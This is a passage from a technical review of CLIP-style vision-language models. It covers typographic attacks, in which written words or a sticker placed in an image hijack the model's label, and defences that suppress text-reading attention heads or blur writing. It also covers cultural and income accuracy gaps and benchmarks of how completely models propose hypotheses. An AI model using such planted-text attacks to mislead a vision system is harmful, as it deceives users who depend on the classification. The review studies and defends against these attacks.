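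The 59 episodes were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot had at least carried the object to its destination when there was no sticker. The researchers also placed the sticker where the robot would meet it before the real object. The failure rate of 68 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often robots would fail in ordinary homes. The similarity scores are more informative. Other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, but the goal object and the sticker both scored between 0.28 and 0.30, so no threshold could accept the goal object and reject the sticker.

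### How writing reaches the pooled embedding

CLIP's usual image encoder divides a picture into patches and adds one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the pooled embedding after the last layer. In each layer, several *attention heads* determine how much the class token takes from each patch. If a head gives patch $t$ the weight $a_t$ and the patch supplies the vector $v_t$, the head adds a transformed version of $\sum_t a_t v_t$ to the class token.

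Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, typed a wrong class name onto photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They then trained linear probes on the class token at every layer to identify either the object or the word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers. The word was hard to identify in the early layers but much easier in the second half of the network, and at the final layer the probes identified the word more than 99 percent of the time.

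To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on text:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}.$$

One experiment used 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom. Most attention heads put no extra weight on that region, but a few in the second half of the network weighted it far more heavily than the rest did. The added word became easy to identify only after the layers that contained these heads.

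A head could attend to text without passing on its content, so the researchers also changed how much the selected heads took from the patches and from the class token itself. The written word influenced the label less when the heads took less from the patches, and more when they took more.

The probes could identify the word from the same vector that CLIP uses to recognise objects, so the signals for the word and the object have not completely merged there. They merge in the similarity score, because the caption "apple" matches both the fruit and the letters. A trained probe may be able to separate them, though one that works on typed words may not work on other writing. Hufe and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether they had added a word to an image. It separated the altered images from the originals perfectly, but it classified many originals that contained real writing as free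 of text.

### What suppressing the text heads gains and costs

Dyslexify ranks the heads by their attention to text and switches off their contributions to the class token one at a time. It keeps a head off if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any encoder.

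Two later papers from one group choose the heads differently. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, measure what a head passes on as well as where it attends. They draw random directions $u$ in the space of the head's output and calculate how much a little more attention to patch $t$ would increase the output along $u$:

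$$a_t\Big(v_t\cdot u - \sum_s a_s\, v_s\cdot u\Big).$$

This is positive when the patch contributes more than the head's weighted average. The method suppresses heads where text patches account for an unusually large share of the positive values. It needs 1,280 images with words added in known places, but no class labels. It takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The group's November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learns a set of features for each head from unlabelled images. Some features respond to images that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats. Others respond to images that have nothing in common except writing, and the method suppresses heads dominated by these features. A second version suppresses a head only when its output for the current image is unusually large.

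The table gives average accuracy over the same five encoders. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 images with misleading words, and the next column uses ImageNet photographs to which an image editor added signs, watermarks and other writing.

| Method | RTA-100 (%) | Words edited into photographs (%) | Ordinary photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify | 66.1 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
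| Random directions | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Learned features | 69.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Learned features, only when active | 67.7 | 74.8 | 81.4 |

The Dyslexify figures in the table come from the November paper. Hufe and colleagues' own results average 68.5 percent on RTA-100 and 81.0 percent on ordinary photographs, so the later methods' lead is smaller than it appears in the table. Some drops in accuracy were also larger than the averages show. Suppression based on learned features lowered the largest encoder's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points, but by only 0.4 points when applied selectively.

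A control in the November paper shows that the choice of heads matters. Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each encoder, each set the same size as the one their method had chosen. The average change in accuracy on images with misleading words ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the encoder, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points.

Dyslexify's main drawback is that it makes CLIP worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested this by having CLIP match pictures of words to a list of possible words. Accuracy fell by between 8.6 and 30.5 points, and the smallest encoder dropped from 55.5 to 25.0 percent on the shorter lists. The November paper doesn't measure this loss, but it gives a reason to expect one. Scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words in one encoder and a similar ranking in another. The heads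 respond to writing in general, so suppressing them can't remove misleading words and spare useful ones. If a person's labels meant "bottles marked as poison", suppressing these heads would weaken the signal that the scorer needed.

The loss may be acceptable in some applications. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding misleading words to the images lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and suppressing the text heads brought it back to 81.4 percent.

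In Hufe and colleagues' own comparison, a simpler defence worked better than Dyslexify. It used a text detector to find the writing in each image, then blurred it. For one large encoder, blurring raised accuracy on images with typed words from 46.7 to 79.6 percent, while Dyslexify reached 68.8 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires running the detector on every image, but it leaves the encoder unchanged, so a system can still score the original image when a candidate hypothesis concerns writing.

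Suppression has helped multimodal language models much less. Liu and colleagues found average gains of 0.01 to 1.7 points for seven models on questions about images with misleading words. In one comparison in the November paper, suppressing random heads from the same layers worked about as well as suppressing the selected ones on two of three sets of questions. These language models receive the features of all the image patches, so information about the writing can reach them by other routes.

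### Scores that follow the context

The kind of object in a picture can raise CLIP's score for a part, much as writing in the picture can. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tested whether this score depends on the part being in the picture or on its association with the object's class (*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). They used ImageNet photographs with labelled parts such as heads and paws, historic buildings from MonumAI with features such as arches and columns, and birds from CUB with parts such as beaks and wings.

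Each comparison used one part and two classes, only one of which was associated with the part. The researchers sampled images of the associated class with and without the part, and images of the other class, which never had it. They repeated the sampling ten times and averaged CLIP's score for the part's name in each group. The last column shows how often the images without the part scored higher than those with it.

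| Dataset | Associated class, part present | Associated class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Wrong order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40 |

With the birds, the scores put the groups in the wrong order half the time, as would a score that carried no information about the part. On ImageNet, the part's presence raised the average score by 0.17, while the difference between the two classes when neither showed the part was 4.36, about 26 times as large. A concept bottleneck model that reports "arches" from such scores may only have recognised a style of building that usually has them.

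This evidence is weaker than SCAM's because Kazmierczak and colleagues compared different photographs instead of changing one thing in the same photograph. They acknowledge that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tends to raise those images' scores and may hide some of CLIP's real response to the part. Painting the part out of each photograph would be a better test.

They also tried to improve the score by giving more weight to attention heads whose activity overlaps with the outline of the part. The AUROC for detecting whether the part was present in images of the associated class rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on MonumAI, from 0.50 to 0.60 on ImageNet and from 0.49 to 0.53 on CUB. The method needs images with outlined parts, and even then the AUROCs remain close to chance.

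### When new images can separate an entangled pair

Suppose one person labels photographs of apples "yes" and photographs of other fruit "no". Another labels signs with the word "apple" on them "yes" and signs with other words "no". In both cases the candidate list contains "an apple" and "the word apple". Let $o$ be 1 if the fruit is in the image and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 if the word is there and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the two candidates score

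$$s_1 = 0.20 + 0.09\,o + 0.09\,w, \qquad s_2 = 0.20 + 0.08\,o + 0.08\,w.$$

These invented numbers are close to the range that Iranmanesh and Liu found. An apple without a label and a sign with the word "apple" on it both score 0.29 for "an apple" and 0.28 for "the word apple". Other fruit and other signs score 0.20 for both. Both candidates therefore get an AUROC of 1 for both people, and each person's intended concept ties for the top of the list with one they did not mean.

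The first person could add signs with the word "apple" and label them "no". A good scorer would give every apple a higher score than every sign for "an apple", and a lower score for "the word apple". Here the apples and the signs have equal scores for each candidate, so both candidates get an AUROC of 0.5 when apples are compared with signs. The new images show that neither candidate's scores fit the labels, but they don't help choose between the candidates.

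New images do help if the candidates weigh the fruit and the word differently. Suppose instead that

$$s_1 = 0.20 + 0.09\,o + 0.06\,w, \qquad s_2 = 0.20 + 0.05\,o + 0.09\,w.$$

Both candidates still get an AUROC of 1 on the original fruit photographs. But "an apple" now scores 0.29 on the fruit and 0.26 on the sign, while "the word apple" scores 0.25 on the fruit and 0.29 on the sign. When fruit is compared with signs, the right candidate gets an AUROC of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. In general, if the weights on $o$ and $w$ are positive and in the same ratio for both candidates, they rank every set of images in the same order, so no new image can separate them.

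Rewording the captions can sometimes change that ratio. Soon after the 2021 finding, users discovered that more careful captions greatly reduced the errors caused by handwritten labels. If no wording works, the system needs a different scorer. Blurring the writing would leave the apple's score for "an apple" at 0.29 and lower the sign's to 0.20. A classifier trained on the images can also work. In Aligned AI's benchmark of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them, mismatched images helped because the algorithm trained its own classifiers rather than relying on the scores of two fixed captions.

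Some concepts rarely vary independently of others. Nearly every bird has a beak, so a photograph of a bird with no visible beak usually shows it from behind or crops out its head, and the scorer may respond to the angle or cropping instead of the missing beak. Editing the beak out of a photograph would remove it without changing either, provided the edit left no traces that the scorer could use.

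## Audits by country, culture, income and demographic group

Researchers audit a model by comparing its accuracy on pictures of the same category, such as "stove" or "wedding", from different countries, households or groups of people. Unlike in the experiments with added text, they don't alter the images. The results matter for candidate lists because a scorer scores each candidate against whatever images a person supplies. If CLIP matches the word "stove" to gas hobs much better than to charcoal stoves, the rank of "stove" will depend on whose kitchens are in the photographs.

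### Household objects by income and region

Dollar Street is the main dataset for comparing incomes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries, each with the household's monthly income. Incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices. GeoDE, the usual dataset for comparing regions, has crowdsourced photographs of 40 kinds of object.

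Recent dual encoders show a wide accuracy gap by income and a narrow one by region. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models at Google DeepMind on up to 100 billion image-text pairs. Their largest model recognised 34.1 percent of the Dollar Street objects from households with less than $200 a month and 66.1 percent from households with more than $1,998. On GeoDE, the same model correctly identified the objects in 93.6 percent of photographs from Africa and 96.3 percent from Europe.

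Some of the income gap may come from what the categories contain. Suppose stoves come in several types, the model recognises type $k$ with probability $r_k$ in any home, and a share $p_{gk}$ of the stoves in income group $g$ are of type $k$. Accuracy for the group is then

$$A_g = \sum_k p_{gk}\, r_k.$$

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of gas hobs and 30 percent of charcoal stoves, wherever they are. If gas hobs make up 95 percent of the stoves in rich homes and 20 percent in poor ones, and the rest are charcoal, the model's accuracy is 87 percent for rich homes and 42 percent for poor ones. An audit by income would show a gap of 45 points, although the model recognises each type of stove equally well at every income. Comparing accuracy on the same type of stove across incomes would separate this cause from others, such as poor lighting.

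Dollar Street's labels probably widen the gap too. Clay pots and cooler boxes both appear under "refrigerator", so a model that correctly recognises a clay pot is marked wrong. Such mismatches are more likely in homes that lack the standard object. Nwatu and colleagues used language models to name the object in each photograph and compare it with the label. The name and label disagreed for 38 percent of images on average, though this figure is rough because the language models also make mistakes.

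Nwatu and colleagues then replaced each object's name with a description of its use, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". This narrowed the difference in recall (the share of the right photographs found) between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2, but it lowered CLIP's overall recall. The phrase for a dishwasher, "an object that cleans dishes and utensils", brought up pictures of cooking utensils, as expected from bag-of-words matching. Putting the name and the use in one phrase worked better, clearly improving recall for poorer homes and slightly reducing it for richer ones.

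### What more training data changed

Wang and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train models on 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. They conclude that the extra data did little for standard Western benchmarks but helped substantially with cultural diversity. Their main tables give error rates, so lower is better, but their breakdown by income gives accuracy. The last column below averages the change in error over their three model sizes.

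| Test | Largest model, 10 billion: error (%) | Largest model, 100 billion: error (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 25.6 | 24.9 | −0.7 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO photograph | 42.0 | 42.5 | +0.1 |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.6 | 47.4 | −0.2 |
| GeoDE objects | 4.9 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Landmarks | 40.1 | 38.8 | −1.2 |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 50.2 | 47.6 | −2.4 |
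| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 59.1 | 53.7 | −5.0 |

The large gains were in guessing where a photograph was taken. The researchers tested this by training a classifier, a kind of probe, on ten labelled images per place. The object tests use the similarity between image and text, and on these tests the extra data helped less on Dollar Street than on ImageNet. More data therefore added information about place to the image vectors but did not much improve accuracy in identifying household objects from the similarity score.

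The paper also reports that more data reduced the disparity between groups. This holds for GeoDE, where the gap between the best and worst regions shrank for all three model sizes. But on Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest households fell by about a point for two sizes and rose by 0.6 points for the third. *STAMP* (2026), which predicts how models will do on unfamiliar data, similarly reports that better models were more accurate than weaker models by a wider margin on richer households' photographs than on poorer households'.

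Languages with little text online gained more clearly. Telugu accounts for 0.036 percent of the training data, and the largest model's error rate in finding the image for a Telugu caption fell from 84.4 to 79.6 percent. Wang and colleagues also raised the share of seven such languages to 1 percent each. Retrieval in those languages improved, but errors on Dollar Street objects rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points at every data size, so adding text in a language apparently doesn't substitute for adding pictures of its speakers' homes.

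### What quality filters removed

Developers often discard image-text pairs that look like poor matches. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this filtering by training models on three sets of 5 billion pairs: a random English sample, a set chosen by CLIP, and a set chosen by a filter they had trained. The figures are again error rates.

| Test | Random sample (%) | CLIP filter (%) | Own filter (%) |
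|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Dollar Street objects | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| GeoDE objects | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Landmarks | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 68.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |

Both filters removed much of what a model needs to tell countries apart, and the researchers' own filter also removed much of what a model needs to recognise landmarks. The effect on ordinary objects was mixed, since the researchers' filter gave the best result on Dollar Street. All this evidence is indirect, because it comes from the trained models rather than from inspecting the discarded pairs. The CLIP filter may cause these losses by keeping the pairs CLIP already scores highly, and so discarding pictures of things CLIP handles badly.

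The CLIP filter also narrowed the income gap, from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy fell more for the richest households (3.4 points) than for the poorest (0.8 points). Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement.

### How often a concept occurs in the training data

Models tend to recognise a concept better the more often it occurs in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues established the pattern in 2024, when they found that accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

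$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f.$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same amount, $b$. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds as much as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000, though the second increase takes a thousand times as many new pictures.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same trend across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although some frequent classes also did badly. It then tested a model that was shown rare concepts more often during training. This model did better on rare classes than a comparison model trained on twice as many samples, and it lost almost nothing on frequent ones. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that frequency itself affects performance.

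Word frequency alone cannot explain why a model performs better on kitchens from some countries than from others, because the word "kitchen" is equally frequent in either case. But the number of pictures from each place does differ. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country named in captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and kitchens, in three English-language training sets. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8 percent and South America for 1.8 percent. A country's share had a rank correlation of 0.82 with its GDP. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 percent.

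These shares leave out captions that name no place. In one of the datasets, 83 percent of the captions about kitchens named no place. More pictures also don't guarantee more variety. Norway has more pictures than Mexico, but they are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

An object's surroundings matter as well. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic images that combined an ImageNet object with other things. For two concepts $x$ and $y$, the measure of association was pointwise mutual information,

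$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is positive when the two occur together in training captions more often than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, and there was an 18 percent gap in accuracy between strongly and weakly associated combinations. A stove on an earth floor might be hard to recognise for this reason, although synthetic images are only indirect evidence about real homes.

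Studies have mostly used frequency in pretraining data to explain how well models recognize objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) used counts of 945 nouns to predict how well CLIP retrieves images with new combinations of objects, and left out actions and styles because they are harder to count. Frequency alone does not seem to be enough for models to learn spatial relations, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's CLIP models did not learn left and right even when every training caption stated a relation.

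### Model size and demographic groups

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public dual encoders to see whether larger models rely less on misleading associations. In one test, CelebA, models classify celebrities' hair as blond or not, and blond men are the rarest group. In another, UrbanCars, they classify cars as urban or rural types while the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, vary. Each model's score is its accuracy on its worst group, so high accuracy on blond women does not offset low accuracy on blond men.

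The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with the CelebA score and 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, larger models gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars score rose in 12 of these comparisons and fell in 13, which suggests that size has no consistent effect on it.

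Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars. That figure compares average scores for two datasets that developers had used to train different kinds of model, so selection may not explain all of the gain. CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, and DataComp-1B, a filtered set drawn from the same pools, allow a closer comparison. The average CelebA score was 52.7 percent for CommonPool-1B and 81.1 percent for DataComp-1B, but both averaged 62.0 percent on UrbanCars. Filtering can therefore help a model recognise a common attribute on an unusual person and still remove information about less photographed places, as in the tests by country.

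It is unclear whether a bias in CLIP carries over to systems built on it. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected each of ten similarly accurate CLIP models to the same frozen language model by training a small network between them. They calculated 28 correlations between the bias of the CLIP models and the bias of the systems built on them. One, for example, compared how unevenly a CLIP model retrieved captions for lighter- and darker-skinned people with how unevenly the system built on it answered questions about them. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

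The researchers also found that the models' representations became much more alike after this training, which would explain why the original differences mattered less. They cite work by Ghate and colleagues showing that CLIP's biases affect tasks that use it without further training. A CLIP scorer is used this way, so its biases probably affect the ranking directly. A captioning model built on CLIP may have acquired different biases, so it needs its own audit.

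Results for one collection of photographs may not apply to another. Ramos and colleagues measured gender bias in 29 CLIP models. They found that, across the models, bias on all their photographs correlated with bias on watermarked photographs (0.59), but hardly at all with bias on sports photographs (−0.01).

### Cultural questions for chat models and language models

Multimodal chat models can answer questions that a dual encoder cannot, so researchers also test them on customs and values. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a country, a question about values and two possible answers, and asked which answer better fitted the country. Across 13 countries, the models were right 72.8 percent of the time when the answers were in words and 62.6 percent when they were in pictures. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the models lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing.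 They may have had trouble connecting what they knew to the pictures, or the pictures may have expressed the answers less clearly than the words did.

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) introduces a set of images from 17 countries, of subjects such as markets, architecture and traditional clothing. Each image comes with a true statement and false ones that differ from it in a small cultural or visual detail. The model judges each statement separately, so a model that accepts anything plausible would fail. A scorer has a similar task when several candidates on a list nearly fit.

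The title of a June 2026 paper, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, describes a different weakness that text-only models may have. If this also happens when a language model proposes candidates, it could work out from the captions that the photographs come from Lagos and still suggest only concepts typical of American photographs, leaving out relevant concepts that it does represent.

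### Three ways a candidate list can go wrong

A low score for a country or income group can reflect at least three different problems, which affect a candidate list differently.

A concept may be missing from the list because the model does not recognise it. Suppose a person labels photographs "yes" if they show a calabash, a container made from a dried gourd, and "no" if they show some other container. The captioning model describes both sets as brown bowls, and the list contains "bowl", "pottery" and "wooden object" but not "calabash". If someone adds "calabash" and it gets an AUROC near 0.5, the scorer does not recognise calabashes either. If it gets an AUROC near 1, the scorer does recognise them, and the concept was missing only because it had not been proposed.

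A list built from existing class names would still leave out rare objects. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled version of Dollar Street, including calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the class lists of seven datasets. ImageNet's list had 8 of them, COCO's had 2, and Open Images, with almost 20,000 classes, had 61. Of the 100 objects, 34 were on none of the seven lists.

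A low AUROC also doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the image vectors. Basu and colleagues needed to check whether things like houses and kitchens were visible in photographs from many regions. CLIP's similarity score reached 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, with about 500 labelled photographs for each kind of thing, reached 0.88. The image vectors therefore contained much of the information that the similarity score missed.

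In other cases, the model knows the object under a broader or foreign name. Suppose the person means "things that keep food cool". The "yes" photographs are 60 percent electric refrigerators and 40 percent clay cooling pots, while the "no" photographs show cooking pots. If "refrigerator" scores high on the electric ones and equally low on all the pots, its AUROC is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

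It may well top the list, and the user could conclude that the label means the appliance. "Clay pot" would fare worse, because it also fits many of the "no" photographs. A phrase that describes function, such as "an object that keeps food cool", would be a better candidate if the scorer could apply it.

The third problem is that one typical instance can stand for the whole category. Suppose the "yes" photographs show weddings from many countries, the "no" photographs show other parties, and the scorer gives "wedding" a high score only when a photograph shows a white dress. If half the weddings include a white dress and none of the other parties do, "wedding" and "a woman in a white dress" both get an AUROC of 0.75. The right word is on the list and may rank first, but a system that uses the "wedding" scores to classify new photographs will miss every wedding without a white dress. A proposer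 that favours its most probable suggestions can make this worse by leaving out rarer forms of wedding.

Image generators show the same narrowing. Basu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion v1.3 produce 250 pictures for each combination of thing and country. Most looked realistic, but they covered almost none of the variety in real photographs. The cars the model drew for India, for example, tended to be old and dilapidated. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared four later generators across 16 countries and found less variety in the newer ones.

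A similar pattern appears when a dual encoder matches faces to countries. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) compared photographs of faces with captions such as "A person from China". BLIP-2 matched 80 percent of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the options also included Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. A face does not reveal a nationality, so there was no right answer, and the result shows only the model's default country. A single adjective can change that default. For East Asian faces, BLIP-2's most frequent match was South Korea for "smart", Japan for "talented" and the Philippines for "criminal".

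### Causes and groups that audits miss

Countries and households differ in many ways at once, including the objects people own, the rooms they keep them in, the cameras they use and the words they use in captions. An audit that finds lower accuracy in one group doesn't identify which of these differences is responsible. Changing the training data, as in the experiments with filters and rare concepts, comes closer to identifying the cause. Photographing the same stove in different kitchens would also help, because it would vary the setting while keeping the object the same.

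Audits also cover only the groups their designers chose to include. Dollar Street has 4,704 images from India, 45 from Canada and none from Oceania. The language-model benchmark in *The Culture Within* (2026) covers 75 countries, including Tonga and Samoa, but none in West Africa, so it leaves out Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. National averages can hide differences between regions, or between cities and villages.

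Someone using a candidate list can run a small audit on their own photographs by calculating each candidate's AUROC separately for each place or group. If "stove" gets 0.95 on photographs from one country and 0.55 on those from another, either the label means something other than "stove" or the scorer doesn't recognise the second country's stoves. Looking at the lowest-scoring "yes" photographs usually shows which explanation is right.

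## Tests of whether models list the right candidate concepts

Most tests of CLIP use phrases that researchers chose in advance. Such a test can show that CLIP doesn't recognise "cup left of plate", but not whether a model would have suggested the phrase. To test that, researchers have to let a model write its own candidates and compare them with a known answer.

### Puzzles with a complete set of answers

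*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on small puzzles for which a computer program can list every valid answer. In some, the model must work out which parts of a system affect which others. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. The chain A → B → C would explain this, as would the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C. Other puzzles show stacks of blocks from above and ask how high each stack could be. Three stacks of up to three blocks each allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 answers. The rest ask for logical expressions, built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not", that could link a trait in two parents to a trait in their offspring.

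Let $M$ be the number of valid hypotheses and $N$ the number of proposals the model makes. HypoSpace has three measures:

- *Validity* is the share of the $N$ proposals that fit the observations.
- *Uniqueness* is the share of the $N$ proposals that do not repeat an earlier one.
- *Recovery* is the number of different valid hypotheses among the proposals, divided by $M$.

A model that gives the same correct answer to the block puzzle 27 times has a validity of 100 percent, but its uniqueness and recovery are 3.7 percent. Recovery matters most for a candidate list because, if a person is equally likely to have meant any of the valid hypotheses, recovery is the probability that the intended one is on the list.

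### Why more samples may add little

Suppose that each proposal is an independent draw, and that the model proposes the valid hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$. The chance of missing $h$ in all $N$ draws is $(1-p(h))^N$, so the chance of finding it at least once is $1-(1-p(h))^N$. Adding these chances over all valid hypotheses gives the expected number found, and dividing by $M$ gives the expected recovery:

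$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\Big(1-(1-p(h))^N\Big).$$

Now suppose that the model has $K$ favourite hypotheses, with a total probability of $a$. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum. Any other hypothesis adds at most $N\,p(h)$, because its chance of appearing at least once cannot exceed the sum of its chances on the separate draws. The probabilities of these other hypotheses add up to at most $1-a$, so the expected number of different hypotheses found is at most

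$$K + N(1-a).$$

If a model puts 99 percent of its probability on 5 of 100 valid hypotheses, then 100 samples will contain at most $5 + 100\times 0.01 = 6$ different hypotheses on average. If the other 95 share the remaining 1 percent equally, it takes about 6,600 samples to have an even chance of getting any particular one of them. A model that gave all 100 hypotheses the same probability would produce about 63 of them in its first 100 samples.

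The formula assumes independent draws, so it only loosely describes HypoSpace's own experiments, where the prompts include the model's earlier proposals. It fits somewhat better when a system repeats the same prompt and pools the results. VisDiff does this with new images in each round, and Dunlap and colleagues found that its accuracy improved little after three rounds.

### What the models left out

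Chen and colleagues tested seven models, none newer than August 2025, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. They usually asked each model for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses. The table gives results for the hardest version of each puzzle in the main experiment.

| Model | Systems: recovery (%) | Blocks: recovery (%) | Expressions: validity (%) | Expressions: recovery (%) |
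|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 65.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 36.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 68.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 66.6 | 11.0 |

GPT-4o had the highest validity on the logical expressions, but it repeated itself so often that its recovery was nearly the lowest. A test that checked only whether each answer was correct would have ranked it first.

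GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did so well on the first two puzzles that the researchers gave them larger ones. On a system with 160 valid answers, every proposal was valid, but the models recovered only 71.2, 72.4 and 57.7 percent of the answers, respectively. On a block puzzle with 125 answers, they recovered 75.2, 64.8 and 79.2 percent. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a collapse onto a few preferred answers. However, a program that drew valid answers at random, with no record of its earlier draws, would recover about 63 percent. Five of the six results are above that level, so they are better evidence that the models made poor use of the record of earlier proposals than that they kept to a few answers.

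The logical expressions give clearer evidence of a preference for simpler concepts. GPT-5 found 68 percent of the expressions with three or fewer operators, but no model recovered any with four or five. If models have the same preference when they describe images, they will suggest "cup" and "kitchen" long before "a cup to the left of a plate".

Models also stopped too early. On one puzzle with 40 valid expressions, GPT-4o found 9 and described its search as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after 23 and Grok 4 after 22, and both described their lists as sufficient. A model's claim that its list is complete is therefore poor evidence that nothing is missing.

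Neither making the output more random nor asking for three times as many proposals reliably raised recovery. Asking for more proposals changed recovery by +1.8 points for Claude Opus 4, −1.4 for GPT-4o and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues had more success with *stratified decoding*, which asks for expressions with no operators, then with exactly one, then two, and so on. Recovery rose for four of the seven models, by 9.0 points for GPT-4o, 7.7 for Claude Opus 4, 3.9 for Grok 4 and 3.8 for Llama. Grok 4 went from recovering none of the complex expressions to recovering 17.2 percent. Recovery fell by 7.7 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for DeepSeek-R1, which had been among the better models. The method also allocated requests to each level of complexity according to how many valid answers it had. A user who doesn't know the answers can't do that, so the gains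 may be smaller in practice.

### Telling a model which kinds of attribute to consider

A designer could apply the same idea to images by asking separately for candidates about shape, colour, position and so on. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tested something close to this. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, one of its parts or something else.

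In the main test, a model receives one image that shows an unknown concept and a few that do not, then classifies further images by whether they show the concept. The images are of synthetic animals that combine a shape, a texture and a pattern, and each concept depends on only one of these attributes. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without the concept, so guessing gives 0.5.

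Ogata and colleagues compared several kinds of help. One was a hint that the attributes were shape, texture and pattern, and that only one of them defined the concept. In two other methods, they gave no hint but asked the model to list possible attributes, eliminate those that the negative examples shared, and apply what was left. The model did all these steps in a single reply in one method and in separate calls in the other. They tested the separate calls only on models with public weights.

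| Model | Examples only | With the hint | List and eliminate in one reply | List and eliminate in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.551 | 0.659 | 0.595 | 0.693 |
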